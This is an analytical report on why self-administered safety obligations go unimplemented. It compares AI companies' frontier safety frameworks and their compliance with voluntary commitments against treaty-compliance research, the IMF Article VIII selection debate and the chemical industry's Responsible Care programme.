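# Why self-administered safety obligations go unimplemented and what raises compliance

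## What self-administered safety obligations are and how to judge compliance

A self-administered safety obligation is a duty to prevent harm that an organisation largely defines, carries out and assesses itself. A chemical company takes on such a duty when it joins Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own safety programme. A developer of artificial intelligence (AI) does so when it publishes rules for testing its most dangerous models and promises to follow them. Researchers who study treaties, pollution control, medicine and industry self-regulation have long asked why organisations leave so many of these duties partly or wholly undone.

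Self-administration is still the main form of control for the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage their risks remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law.

### From pledge to inspection

Obligations differ in how much the bound organisation decides for itself, and it decides most under a voluntary pledge. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, had agreed at a summit in Seoul to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which provided for no inspector and no penalty.

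An AI company's safety framework is its published set of rules for testing its most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides responsibility for safeguards among three bodies, all part of OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

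Legislators can require such a framework but let the company write it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with their own frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the document, OpenAI itself will update the text as its processes and the legal requirements change.

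In American regulation of medical devices, by contrast, outsiders judge the result. The maker of a device that uses AI must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of safety and efficacy, and the agency can later order a recall or withdraw its authorisation. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI. He rated the FDA's accountability as strong and described the voluntary commitments of AI companies as the weakest institutional design of the six. These ratings are one analyst's judgement, but the FDA can clearly overrule a manufacturer, and nobody who accepted the Seoul pledge gave an outsider that power.

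### How a safety framework works

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one that September. In the Seoul pledge, companies then jointly promised to do what only a few had been doing. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The pledge commits each signatory to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. The company must set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it will keep risks below them, and state what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, it must not develop or deploy the model.

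The signatories kept a good deal of discretion. Each sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and may change its approach if it publicly explains why. Each also promises to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its adherence.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Under most of them, if a test shows that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company applies certain safeguards or holds the model back.

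The company begins with a threat model, a plausible path from what an AI model can do to a catastrophe. The most common threat models involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The company then uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its framework calls for new safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without a human once someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

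Then the company tests the model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices and measured how well it automated acquiring a pathogen. Half-hearted testing can make a dangerous model look harmless, so some frameworks include a promise to draw out the model's full abilities.

If the model reaches a threshold, the company has to apply safeguards. Some limit misuse by customers, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its outputs, or restricting access to vetted users. Others protect the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), because a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's controls.

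Someone must then decide whether to release the model. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body must first accept a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards are sufficient. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. Meta's framework prohibits releasing a model at its "high" risk level and requires Meta to stop development at the "critical" level if it cannot mitigate the danger.

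METR also counted how many of the twelve frameworks contain each element. All twelve include deployment safeguards, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy, and eleven cover the security of model weights. The elements most likely to cost a company money are rarer. Nine frameworks have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, eight have conditions for halting development, and seven promise to elicit full capabilities. These counts somewhat overstate the frameworks' strength, because METR counted whether a passage exists, not how strictly it binds the company. For example, METR counted OpenAI as having a condition for halting deployment because its framework lets an advisory group recommend more safeguards and lets leadership decide.

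Companies have revised their rules since that comparison. METR examined version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but by July the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, which centres on a safety roadmap and periodic risk reports. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also preparing a new version of its framework. The basic design has spread into law as well. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces parts of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act to the companies' frameworks.

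### Why compliance is not effect

Judging whether an obligation works involves four separate questions: whether the organisation adopted the policy, whether it carried the policy out, whether its behaviour changed as a result, and whether the risk fell.

An organisation can adopt a safety obligation without complying with it, and can comply without the obligation having changed what it does. By the end of 2025, twenty companies had accepted the Seoul pledge and twelve frameworks were public, but these figures measure only adoption. Compliance is agreement between what an organisation does and what its obligation requires. Effect is the difference between what the organisation does and what it would have done without the obligation.

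Parties can comply fully with an obligation and still not achieve its purpose. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), a study of treaties by two American lawyers, gives the example of the International Whaling Convention. Its members kept fully to the quotas their commission set, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Some invented figures make the arithmetic clear. Suppose that 100 companies accept a rule to test every model for one day before release. Ninety-four did so already, and one more now begins. Compliance is 95%, and the rule has changed the conduct of a single company. Suppose instead that the rule is to give outside experts a month with every model and to delay release until they finish. Five companies did so already, and fifty do so now. Half of the companies are in breach, yet the rule has changed the conduct of forty-five. In each case

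effect = share that complies − share that would have done the same anyway,

which gives 95 − 94 = 1 percentage point for the easy rule and 50 − 5 = 45 for the demanding one.

Even this understates the effect a demanding rule can have, because an organisation can improve its conduct and still be in breach. Without the rule, a company might have given the outside experts no time at all; with it, the company gives them two weeks, which is still too little to comply. Speed limits are a familiar example. Chayes and Chayes observe that average speed on American interstate highways is perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit, and that the police mostly let it pass. Counting violations would make the limit look like a failure, though drivers might well go faster without it.

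Nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so the treaty's effect is hard to measure. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, base their argument on a treaty's depth, which is the distance between what it requires and what a state would have done in its absence. Depth can be estimated from the state of affairs at signing or by projecting the earlier trend forward, but they concede that both methods are crude. Comparing members with non-members is vulnerable to selection effects, because a difference that existed before anyone joined can be mistaken for a result of joining.

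Compliance does not guarantee reduced risk, even when it changes a company's behavior considerably. A company may follow its framework exactly and still release a dangerous model if it set the threshold too high or its tests missed the dangerous ability.

### Three explanations of non-compliance

Chayes and Chayes hold that states seldom break treaties on purpose. States help write the treaties they sign, so the terms already reflect their interests. Officials follow an existing rule by default because weighing its advantages and disadvantages each time would take effort they prefer to spend elsewhere. They also feel bound by law. Chayes and Chayes attribute most apparent breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity (the money, staff, methods and internal authority needed to meet an obligation), or the time that large changes take.

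One of Chayes and Chayes's examples of ambiguity is, in effect, a self-administered obligation. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted a missile defence in space, but a treaty with the Soviet Union barred tests of missile-defence "components". The Defense Department set up a legal unit to check each planned test against internal rules. The unit applied the rules conscientiously and found the tests lawful. But the rules were secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and Chayes and Chayes doubt the United States would have accepted similar tests by the Soviet Union.

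Chayes and Chayes use the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as an example of incapacity. Four years after states signed it, only about half of the members had fully reported their consumption of these chemicals. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not gather the data without technical help. If cases like this are typical, clearer wording, assistance and openness should raise compliance, and punishment should add little. But Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that nobody can measure how often states comply in general. They assume a tendency to comply because the assumption is useful for improving treaties.

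Downs and colleagues accept that compliance with treaties is usually high, but deny that this is good news. They describe a school board member who counts mistakes at concerts, finds that orchestras that cut their rehearsals by three quarters play as accurately as the rest, and concludes that rehearsals waste money. She overlooks that those orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties, so high compliance without punishment may mean only that they promised little.

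They support the point with a model of two states that agree to cut tariffs. Both gain if both keep the agreement, but each can temporarily gain more by cheating. The deeper the cut, the faster this temptation grows relative to the treaty's benefits. With the numbers they assume, a threat to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to sustain a cut of 5%, while a threat to suspend it forever can sustain a cut of at most about 37%. These figures are illustrative rather than estimates for real tariffs, but the model implies that as promises deepen, either punishment grows or compliance falls.

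Some historical evidence supports the theory that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. When governments deepened their trade commitments in the 1990s, they also made retaliation against violators close to automatic under the new World Trade Organization. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was ambitious but weakly enforced, and there were violations that ambiguity cannot explain. For example, Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%. Some deep arms-control treaties of the late Cold War are harder to reconcile with the theory, since they held despite little enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the political collapse of the Soviet bloc had changed what its governments would have done even without the treaties. That may be right, but the theory is hard to refute if deep treaties can be reclassified as shallow after the fact.

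The two camps also read the Montreal Protocol differently. Downs and colleagues cite research concluding that it codified cuts polluters were already prepared to make. Chayes and Chayes stress that the commitments grew in stages, from a convention without substantive duties in 1985 to a promise to halve consumption in 1987 and a promise to phase it out completely in 1990. A shallow promise can therefore be a first step, but high compliance with it is little evidence of how well parties will comply with later ones.

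Sociologists of organisations start by asking why organisations adopt formal policies at all. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many do so because society expects it of a proper organisation. The policy brings legitimacy and resources whether or not it improves the work. Where it gets in the way of the work, organisations tend towards decoupling, which means they adopt the policy formally but leave daily practice unchanged. Managers leave the activity to professionals, keep goals vague, avoid collecting data on results, and reduce inspection to a formality. Nobody has to conspire for this to happen, because staff and outsiders assume that everybody is acting in good faith and so do not check. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling most where output is hard to evaluate, and gave research and development units as one example. Their article sets out propositions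 but does not test them.

Lauren Edelman applied the idea to law. According to *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode about her research, the US Civil Rights Act banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it, so employers themselves settled what discrimination meant and how to measure compliance. *Working Law* argues that the resulting policies were often largely symbolic, and that lawyers and judges gradually adopted the employers' understanding of the law. Edelman lists ambiguous law and the lack of clear measures of results among the conditions that favour this outcome. Chayes and Chayes also consider ambiguity important, but they hold that parties frequently act on rival readings of a rule in good faith. They think no rule for future conduct can avoid ambiguity altogether, and that negotiators sometimes choose it because general wording serves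 the purpose better or covers a disagreement they cannot settle.

An AI company might release a model without a test that its framework requires. If the cause was ambiguity or incapacity, the staff were unsure whether the rule covered the model or were too few to run the test, and a clearer rule or a larger team would have prevented the lapse. If Downs and colleagues are right, the company knew the test was required, but an early release was worth more than any likely penalty. A larger penalty would then do much more to prevent the lapse than extra staff would. If the framework was symbolic, publishing it was enough to serve its purpose. The company would then probably have a polished document, few records of results, and no one responsible for noticing the missing test.

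None of this theory was developed for AI companies, and the treaty research in particular applies to them only in part. Unlike a state, a company is subject to a government that could punish a breach. But its rivals cannot easily retaliate in kind when it skips a safety test, the way a country can match another's tariff.

### Where an obligation can fail

An obligation passes through several steps between promise and result, and it can fail at each of them:

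1. Signing. The organisations that pose the most danger may stay out, or poor performers may join to borrow the scheme's good name, which economists call adverse selection.
2. Wording. The text may ask for nothing new, or leave the organisation free to decide later what it meant.
3. Execution. The people responsible may lack the time, the methods or the authority to delay a profitable release.
4. Reporting. A company describes the tests and safeguards of a released model in a system card (some companies say model card), and it chooses what to put in.
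5. Checking. Unless an outside body carries out a third-party compliance review, an assessment of whether the company follows its own framework, the author of the report is also its only judge.
6. Punishment. Customers, investors or regulators may learn of a breach and do nothing about it.
7. Revision. The organisation may rewrite the rule just as it begins to bind, and so remain in full compliance with a weaker promise.

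## How far AI companies have carried out their safety commitments

In 2023 the White House persuaded fifteen AI companies to accept eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing their own models for dangerous behaviour by attacking them (known as red-teaming), guarding model weights against theft, and reporting publicly on their models' abilities and safety tests. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of compliance in the companies' own publications.

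The study split the commitments into 30 indicators, each tied to a passage of the text, and scored every company one or zero on each indicator. A company earned the point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it committed to in that passage. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

On average, the companies earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83%), ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 4 points (13%). Scores also differed widely between commitments. The numbers in brackets below are counts of companies, out of sixteen, based on the study's published scores.

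| Commitment | Average score | Indicator most companies met | Indicator fewest companies met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Tools to recognise the company's own content (15) | Marking audio (14) |
| Public reporting | 64% | Model capabilities (16) | Safety evaluations (5) |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Safety research (12) | Empowered trust and safety team (2) |
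| Information sharing | 53% | Joining a forum (16) | Sharing with government (2) |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Using outside experts (8) | Covering every listed risk (2) |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | Supporting research on them (9) | Helping citizens understand AI (0) |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Adding AI to an existing scheme (7) | Starting a new scheme (4) |
| Model weight security | 23% | Secure storage (5) | Detecting insider threats (2) |

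The top score of 92% is misleadingly high because half of the companies make no models that produce audio or images, and Wang and colleagues gave them full marks by default. The other eight still average about 84%, which is higher than the companies' average on any other commitment. Many of the eight follow a shared industry standard for recording where content came from, and six sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind it.

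For model weight security, the study's abstract gives an average score of 17%, with eleven of the sixteen companies scoring zero. Its tables show an average of 23% and ten zeros. The six-point difference comes from Palantir, which gets full marks in the tables because, as far as the graders know, it does not develop frontier models. With either average, this is the companies' worst result.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Extra time probably explains little of the gap, because both groups had more than fifteen months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the early signatories' business practices, which would make the gap partly a selection effect. Signing early probably matters little in itself. Six of the seven early signatories belong to the Frontier Model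 Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and those six had the highest scores, averaging 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average.

Wang and colleagues summarise an earlier inquiry in which *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven early signatories how far they had carried out their commitments. Six replied. The magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and public reporting. The progress on red-teaming fits the scores, in which six of those seven companies earned the point for internal red-teaming and only one of the other nine did.

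### How one indicator is scored

In the seventh commitment, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with harmful uses of a company's products. The White House did not define empowerment, so Wang and colleagues set their own criterion, which requires a company's documents to name such a team and show that it has enough resources or authority to address risks.

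The researchers began with each company's main documents, such as model cards, safety policies and blog posts. They then used an AI search tool to look for anything else the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit the passage. Two researchers scored the company separately, each giving a source and a quotation, and the whole team settled any disagreement.

Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering a trust and safety team. Both include trust and safety assessments in their pre-launch process and authorise their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI missed the point because its documents described a Safety and Security Committee but no trust and safety team. Anthropic described faster safety work as a company goal, but the graders did not accept this as evidence of an empowered team. If any internal body with power over safety had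 counted, OpenAI might well have earned the point.

The two graders initially agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions. Random scoring at the study's average rate would have produced agreement on about half. The scores are therefore informative, but almost a quarter of them were decided through discussion.

The overall average also depends on how the scores are added up. It drops from 53% to 49% if each of the eight commitments counts equally, instead of each of the 30 indicators. Leaving out the default points for companies that make no audio, images or frontier models lowers the original 53% to about 50%. These choices don't change the general picture, but a difference of a few points between two companies means little.

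### Why public evidence can mislead in both directions

A company could miss a point without having broken its commitment, because it may have done the work without describing it, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Salesforce ran nineteen internal red-teaming exercises but earned no point for them, because nothing showed that they covered national security and the other required areas. Anthropic's policy described access controls but did not specify that they applied to model weights, so the company missed the point for restricting access to the weights.

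Developers have the strongest case for secrecy about security, because describing their defences in detail could help an attacker. The low score for weight security may therefore reflect a failure to disclose measures as well as a failure to take them. Still, for each of the three security indicators, at least one developer published enough to earn the point, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the others could probably disclose more without harm.

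Public evidence can also make compliance look better than it is. The graders gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. More basically, a published policy does not show that staff follow it. A company where decoupling has occurred and staff ignore the policy can earn the same point as a competitor whose staff follow theirs. True compliance could therefore be higher or lower than 53%.

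Which models the commitments cover is open to dispute. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any the industry had released, while the September text covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, and a signatory could argue that the commitments never applied to that model.

Anthropic has made outside checking somewhat easier by publishing a web page that lists its commitments and matches them to its actions, though the page is still the company's own account. There is less evidence on compliance with safety frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside assessments remain limited because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standard external audit exists.

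### Grading the text of the frameworks

Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI measured only how much companies promise in their safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A promise that the company "may" do something earned a lower score than a promise that it will.

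In the revised 2026 version, overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the criteria are deliberately more demanding than anything the AI industry has yet achieved. But lack of know-how cannot be the whole explanation, because a company that copied the best passage any competitor had written on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance (who makes decisions, who oversees them and who audits them), where the best existing passages together would score 75% and the median company scores 20%.

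None of the twelve companies gives a number for the greatest risk it is willing to impose on society, and none commits to a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified.

These scores measure promises and cannot show whether companies keep them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may overrate a company that writes a detailed framework but follows it poorly, and mention that xAI released a model without the model card its framework had led readers to expect. The scores may also underrate a careful company that writes little down. Meta (21%) finishes just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%) because its text is more explicit, whereas assessments that include research and model cards put Google DeepMind well ahead. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The study discloses this, but the result still deserves less weight.

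The study contains one direct test of compliance. Every company that accepted the Seoul pledge promised to publish a framework, and Stelling and colleagues name six that had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Writing a document is among the easiest of the pledge's requirements.

### The AI Safety Index

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains, using company documents, safety benchmarks, press reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Each expert graded the domains within their competence and decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades for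 each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

No company in the index scored above a C+. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic received 2.66 (C+), OpenAI 2.28 (C), Google DeepMind 2.01 (C) and Meta 1.32 (D+). Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The letter grades look more precise than the method allows. OpenAI's score is 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+, and its grade is given as a C+ in one sentence of the index.

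The Risk Assessment domain comes closest to measuring execution because it covers tests that companies have carried out rather than stated intentions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a C+ in it. The reviewers credited all three with documented testing and outside partners, but found that no company had run trials with human participants to measure how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm, and that almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company.

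The experts also considered factors that have little to do with keeping promises, such as military contracts, benchmark results and positions on legislation. A company that made no commitments can therefore fail the index just like one that broke its commitments. The institute had to assume that official company reports were truthful, and it could not assess spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it.

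The grades are also hard to compare over time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the previous edition, used evidence up to 8 November 2025. Since that edition, the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen and Meta's has risen. Some of these shifts may reflect real changes in conduct; the institute reports, for instance, that four leading developers weakened or dropped pledges to pause. But the panel also gained a member, the institute added indicators on military use and serious incidents, and xAI failed to return the survey for the first time since the first edition.

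The three assessments put the companies in broadly similar order. The table shows those that at least two of them cover.

| Company | White House commitments, 2024 | Framework text | Safety Index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
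| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | F |

The agreement among the three assessments is weaker confirmation than it looks, because all three rely heavily on what companies publish and so favor companies that write a lot about safety.

### Which promises companies keep

Companies most often kept the White House promises that took little effort or helped them sell their products. All sixteen described what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. All sixteen also earned the point for joining a forum on AI safety, because they belonged to a consortium set up by an American government agency. The same commitment called for sharing information with governments, which the graders counted only if the information went beyond what was already public. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, by giving the US AI Safety Institute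 direct access to their models for testing.

Another possible explanation is that commercially useful work is easier to find, because companies advertise what helps them sell and keep quiet about the rest. The commitment on public reporting offers a way to separate the two explanations. The promise was to publish, so a company that published nothing did not keep it, whatever it did in private.

Companies reported more about their models' capabilities and uses than about their risks. All sixteen reported capabilities, fifteen reported prohibited uses, twelve reported limitations and twelve reported appropriate uses. Only seven reported on risks to society, five on evaluations for severe dangers and five on the results of adversarial tests. The companies earned 86% of the points on the first four indicators, which resemble ordinary product documentation, and 35% on the three about risks and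 tests. Part of the difference may be legitimate, because the commitments allowed companies to withhold results that would be irresponsible to publish, and a maker of business software may have had less reason to test for biological weapons risks. Even so, this is the best evidence in the study that companies favour promises they have a commercial reason to keep.

Cost does not explain every result. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, though keeping that promise should not be expensive. The graders were strict on this point. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but OpenAI got no credit because the fund's description covered what AI can do and left out its nature, limitations and impact. Rewards for outsiders who find flaws work better the more widely a company advertises them, yet eight companies scored zero on that commitment.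 No one measured what each promise would cost, so which ones are expensive is a matter of judgement.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies promise in their safety frameworks to share test results with somebody, but most make no clear and binding commitment to stop development if their safeguards prove insufficient.

If companies mainly keep promises that suit them commercially, they may score high on compliance even though the promises changed little. A developer would describe its model's abilities to customers whether or not it had promised the White House to do so. Wang and colleagues have no comparable measurement from before July 2023, so the scores cannot show how much of the other promised conduct would have happened anyway.

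## Who signs up, and how that distorts compliance figures

Organisations choose whether to join a scheme, so members and non-members usually differ before it begins, and this difference can distort a comparison between them in either direction. The obligation looks more effective than it is if careful organisations join because they would have to change little to keep the promise. Careless organisations may also join to benefit from the scheme's good reputation, which makes the obligation look less effective than it is, or even harmful.

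Suppose that 100 companies may join a scheme that requires a certain safety test, and 40 do. Thirty of the 40 would have run the test anyway and joining moves two more to run it, so 32 of the 40 comply, or 80%. Of the 60 companies that stay out, 18 run the test, or 30%. Members are 50 percentage points ahead, yet the scheme changed the conduct of only two companies in 40, an effect of 5 points. The other 45 points were there before anybody joined, because 75% of the future members already ran the test, against 30% of the rest:

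raw gap = effect on members + difference that existed before joining

which here gives 50 = 5 + 45.

Now suppose that the 40 companies that join are poor performers worried about their reputation. Only eight would have run the test anyway. Joining leads six more to run it, so 14 of the 40 comply, or 35%. The 60 outsiders had less need to improve their reputations, and 30 of them run the test, or 50%. Members trail by 15 percentage points even though the scheme raised their compliance by 15 points, because they would have trailed by 30 without it (−15 = 15 − 30). Judging by the raw gaps alone would mean keeping the scheme that led two more companies to run the test and scrapping this one, which led six more to run it.

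In real cases, researchers have to infer how many members would have complied anyway. They have tried hardest to do this for a monetary treaty whose signatories were unusually well behaved and a chemical industry programme whose members were unusually heavy polluters.

### The IMF treaty

Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty promise, among other things, not to restrict everyday payments to foreigners, such as those for imports or interest. Acceptance is voluntary but permanent, and the Fund seldom punishes a breach. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, counted restrictions in up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, with each country in each year as one case. By her counts, governments that had accepted Article VIII kept payments free of restrictions in 74% of cases, and the others did so in 24%. The raw gap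 is 50 points, the same as in the first invented example.

Some of that gap reflects economic circumstances, since a country with healthy reserves and steady growth has less reason to restrict payments. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, controlled for such conditions and for how long a country had gone without restrictions. For two otherwise identical countries, she estimated an 87% probability of restrictions without the commitment and 69% with it. The effect was largest, about 27 points, two years after a government had last restricted payments, and had almost vanished after six years. She attributed the effect to the damage a government does to its reputation with investors when it breaks a public legal promise. But she did not correct for the choice to sign, and wrote in a footnote that it was not obvious how to do so.

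Von Stein reanalysed Simmons's data to make that correction. She suspected that an unmeasured factor, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, led countries both to sign and to keep payments free. The Fund's procedure made this likely, because its staff first encouraged a government to abolish its restrictions and usually urged it to sign only afterwards. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed. After she allowed for economic conditions, governments in those four years behaved no differently from governments that had already signed.

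Her statistical model has one equation for whether a government signs and separate equations for whether signatories and non-signatories restrict payments. In simplified form:

tendency to sign = measured factors + μ

tendency to restrict = measured factors + ε

Here μ and ε stand for everything the researcher could not measure. If they are unrelated, an ordinary regression estimates the treaty's effect correctly. If governments with a high μ tend to have a low ε, the same hidden trait leads them both to sign and to comply, and an ordinary regression counts the trait's effect on compliance as part of the treaty's effect. Von Stein estimated a correlation of −0.53 between μ and ε among signatories, which is strong evidence of selection. Among non-signatories the estimate was −0.34, which could be due to chance.

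After this correction, the commitment lowered the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a government's first year without them. In the second year it had practically no effect, compared with an uncorrected estimate of 23 points. Depending on the year, selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the uncorrected estimate. She concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen. Investors can take a signature as a sign that a government is likely to keep payments free, because usually only governments that have already made the difficult changes get to sign.

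Alternatively, governments may have lifted restrictions before signing because they planned to sign and wanted a good reputation when they did. In that case, the treaty caused the improvement and the correction wrongly removes it. Von Stein replies that such governments would hardly have let their conduct slip afterwards, yet restrictions were rarest in the year of signing and became more common later. Future signatories also restricted payments less than other countries even when they were more than four years from signing. These are good reasons to doubt that anticipation explains all of the improvement, but the prospect of signing could still explain part of it.

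Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection is a real problem but rejected von Stein's conclusion. They argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening does not count against constraint. They also objected that her method relies on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured factors are distributed and is statistically inconsistent, meaning its estimates need not approach the true value as the data grow. In their view, selection explains little of the difference between her results and Simmons's.

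The objection about assumptions is serious. Von Stein had to infer the influence of the hidden traits by assuming that μ and ε jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution. But her evidence on timing does not depend on that assumption, and it shows that much of the good behaviour came before the signature. The remaining dispute is whether the commitment itself then added about 18 points or almost nothing.

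### Responsible Care

In 1984 a chemical release at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership.

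The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed practices but not results, as King and Lenox (2000) explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without naming an amount, and a company could have met it by using less office paper. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive.

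The association did little with these reports at first. According to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, it set no deadline, and only a consultant who added up the figures knew how individual members were doing. In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to implement every practice and let one of its committees see which companies lagged. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association said it had expelled nobody. American competition law also limited how far members of an industry could penalise one another.

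From 1994 a company could ask for an outside review, and about half of the members had done so by July 2000. The reviewers, a mix of chemical industry managers and outsiders, checked whether a company had a management system but not how well it worked. The company decided who could read their report. The association did not require certification by outsiders until 2002.

A heavy polluter had good reason to join such a programme because, after an accident, it could cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. As long as outsiders could not tell good members from bad ones, it could enjoy that protection without cleaning up. Large, well-known companies had a different reason to join, as they had such a large stake in the industry's reputation that they could benefit from improving it even if others did nothing.

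King and Lenox tested these ideas on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, using data from 1987 to 1996. American law required plants above a certain size to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency, whether or not they took part in Responsible Care. King and Lenox weighted these releases by toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and classed a plant as dirty if it emitted more than predicted. Larger, better-known and more specialised companies were more likely to be members in 1990, but so were companies that were dirty by this measure and those in the most polluting branches, so both motives seem to have played a part.

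Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to what their size and branch predicted. King and Lenox also used fixed effects, a method that compares each company with itself over time and so removes every lasting difference between companies. The estimate still pointed to slower improvement among members, but it was no longer statistically significant. This method can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them, since membership in the sample grew only from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996. The lack of significance is therefore weak evidence that membership made no difference.

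King and Lenox also looked at total emissions, for which they could compare the years before and after the programme began. Here the difference stayed significant even with fixed effects. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 12 percentage points among non-members and by about 1 point among members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have prompted the non-members' improvement by drawing public attention to them. Comparing the two groups would then count one of the programme's benefits against it. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

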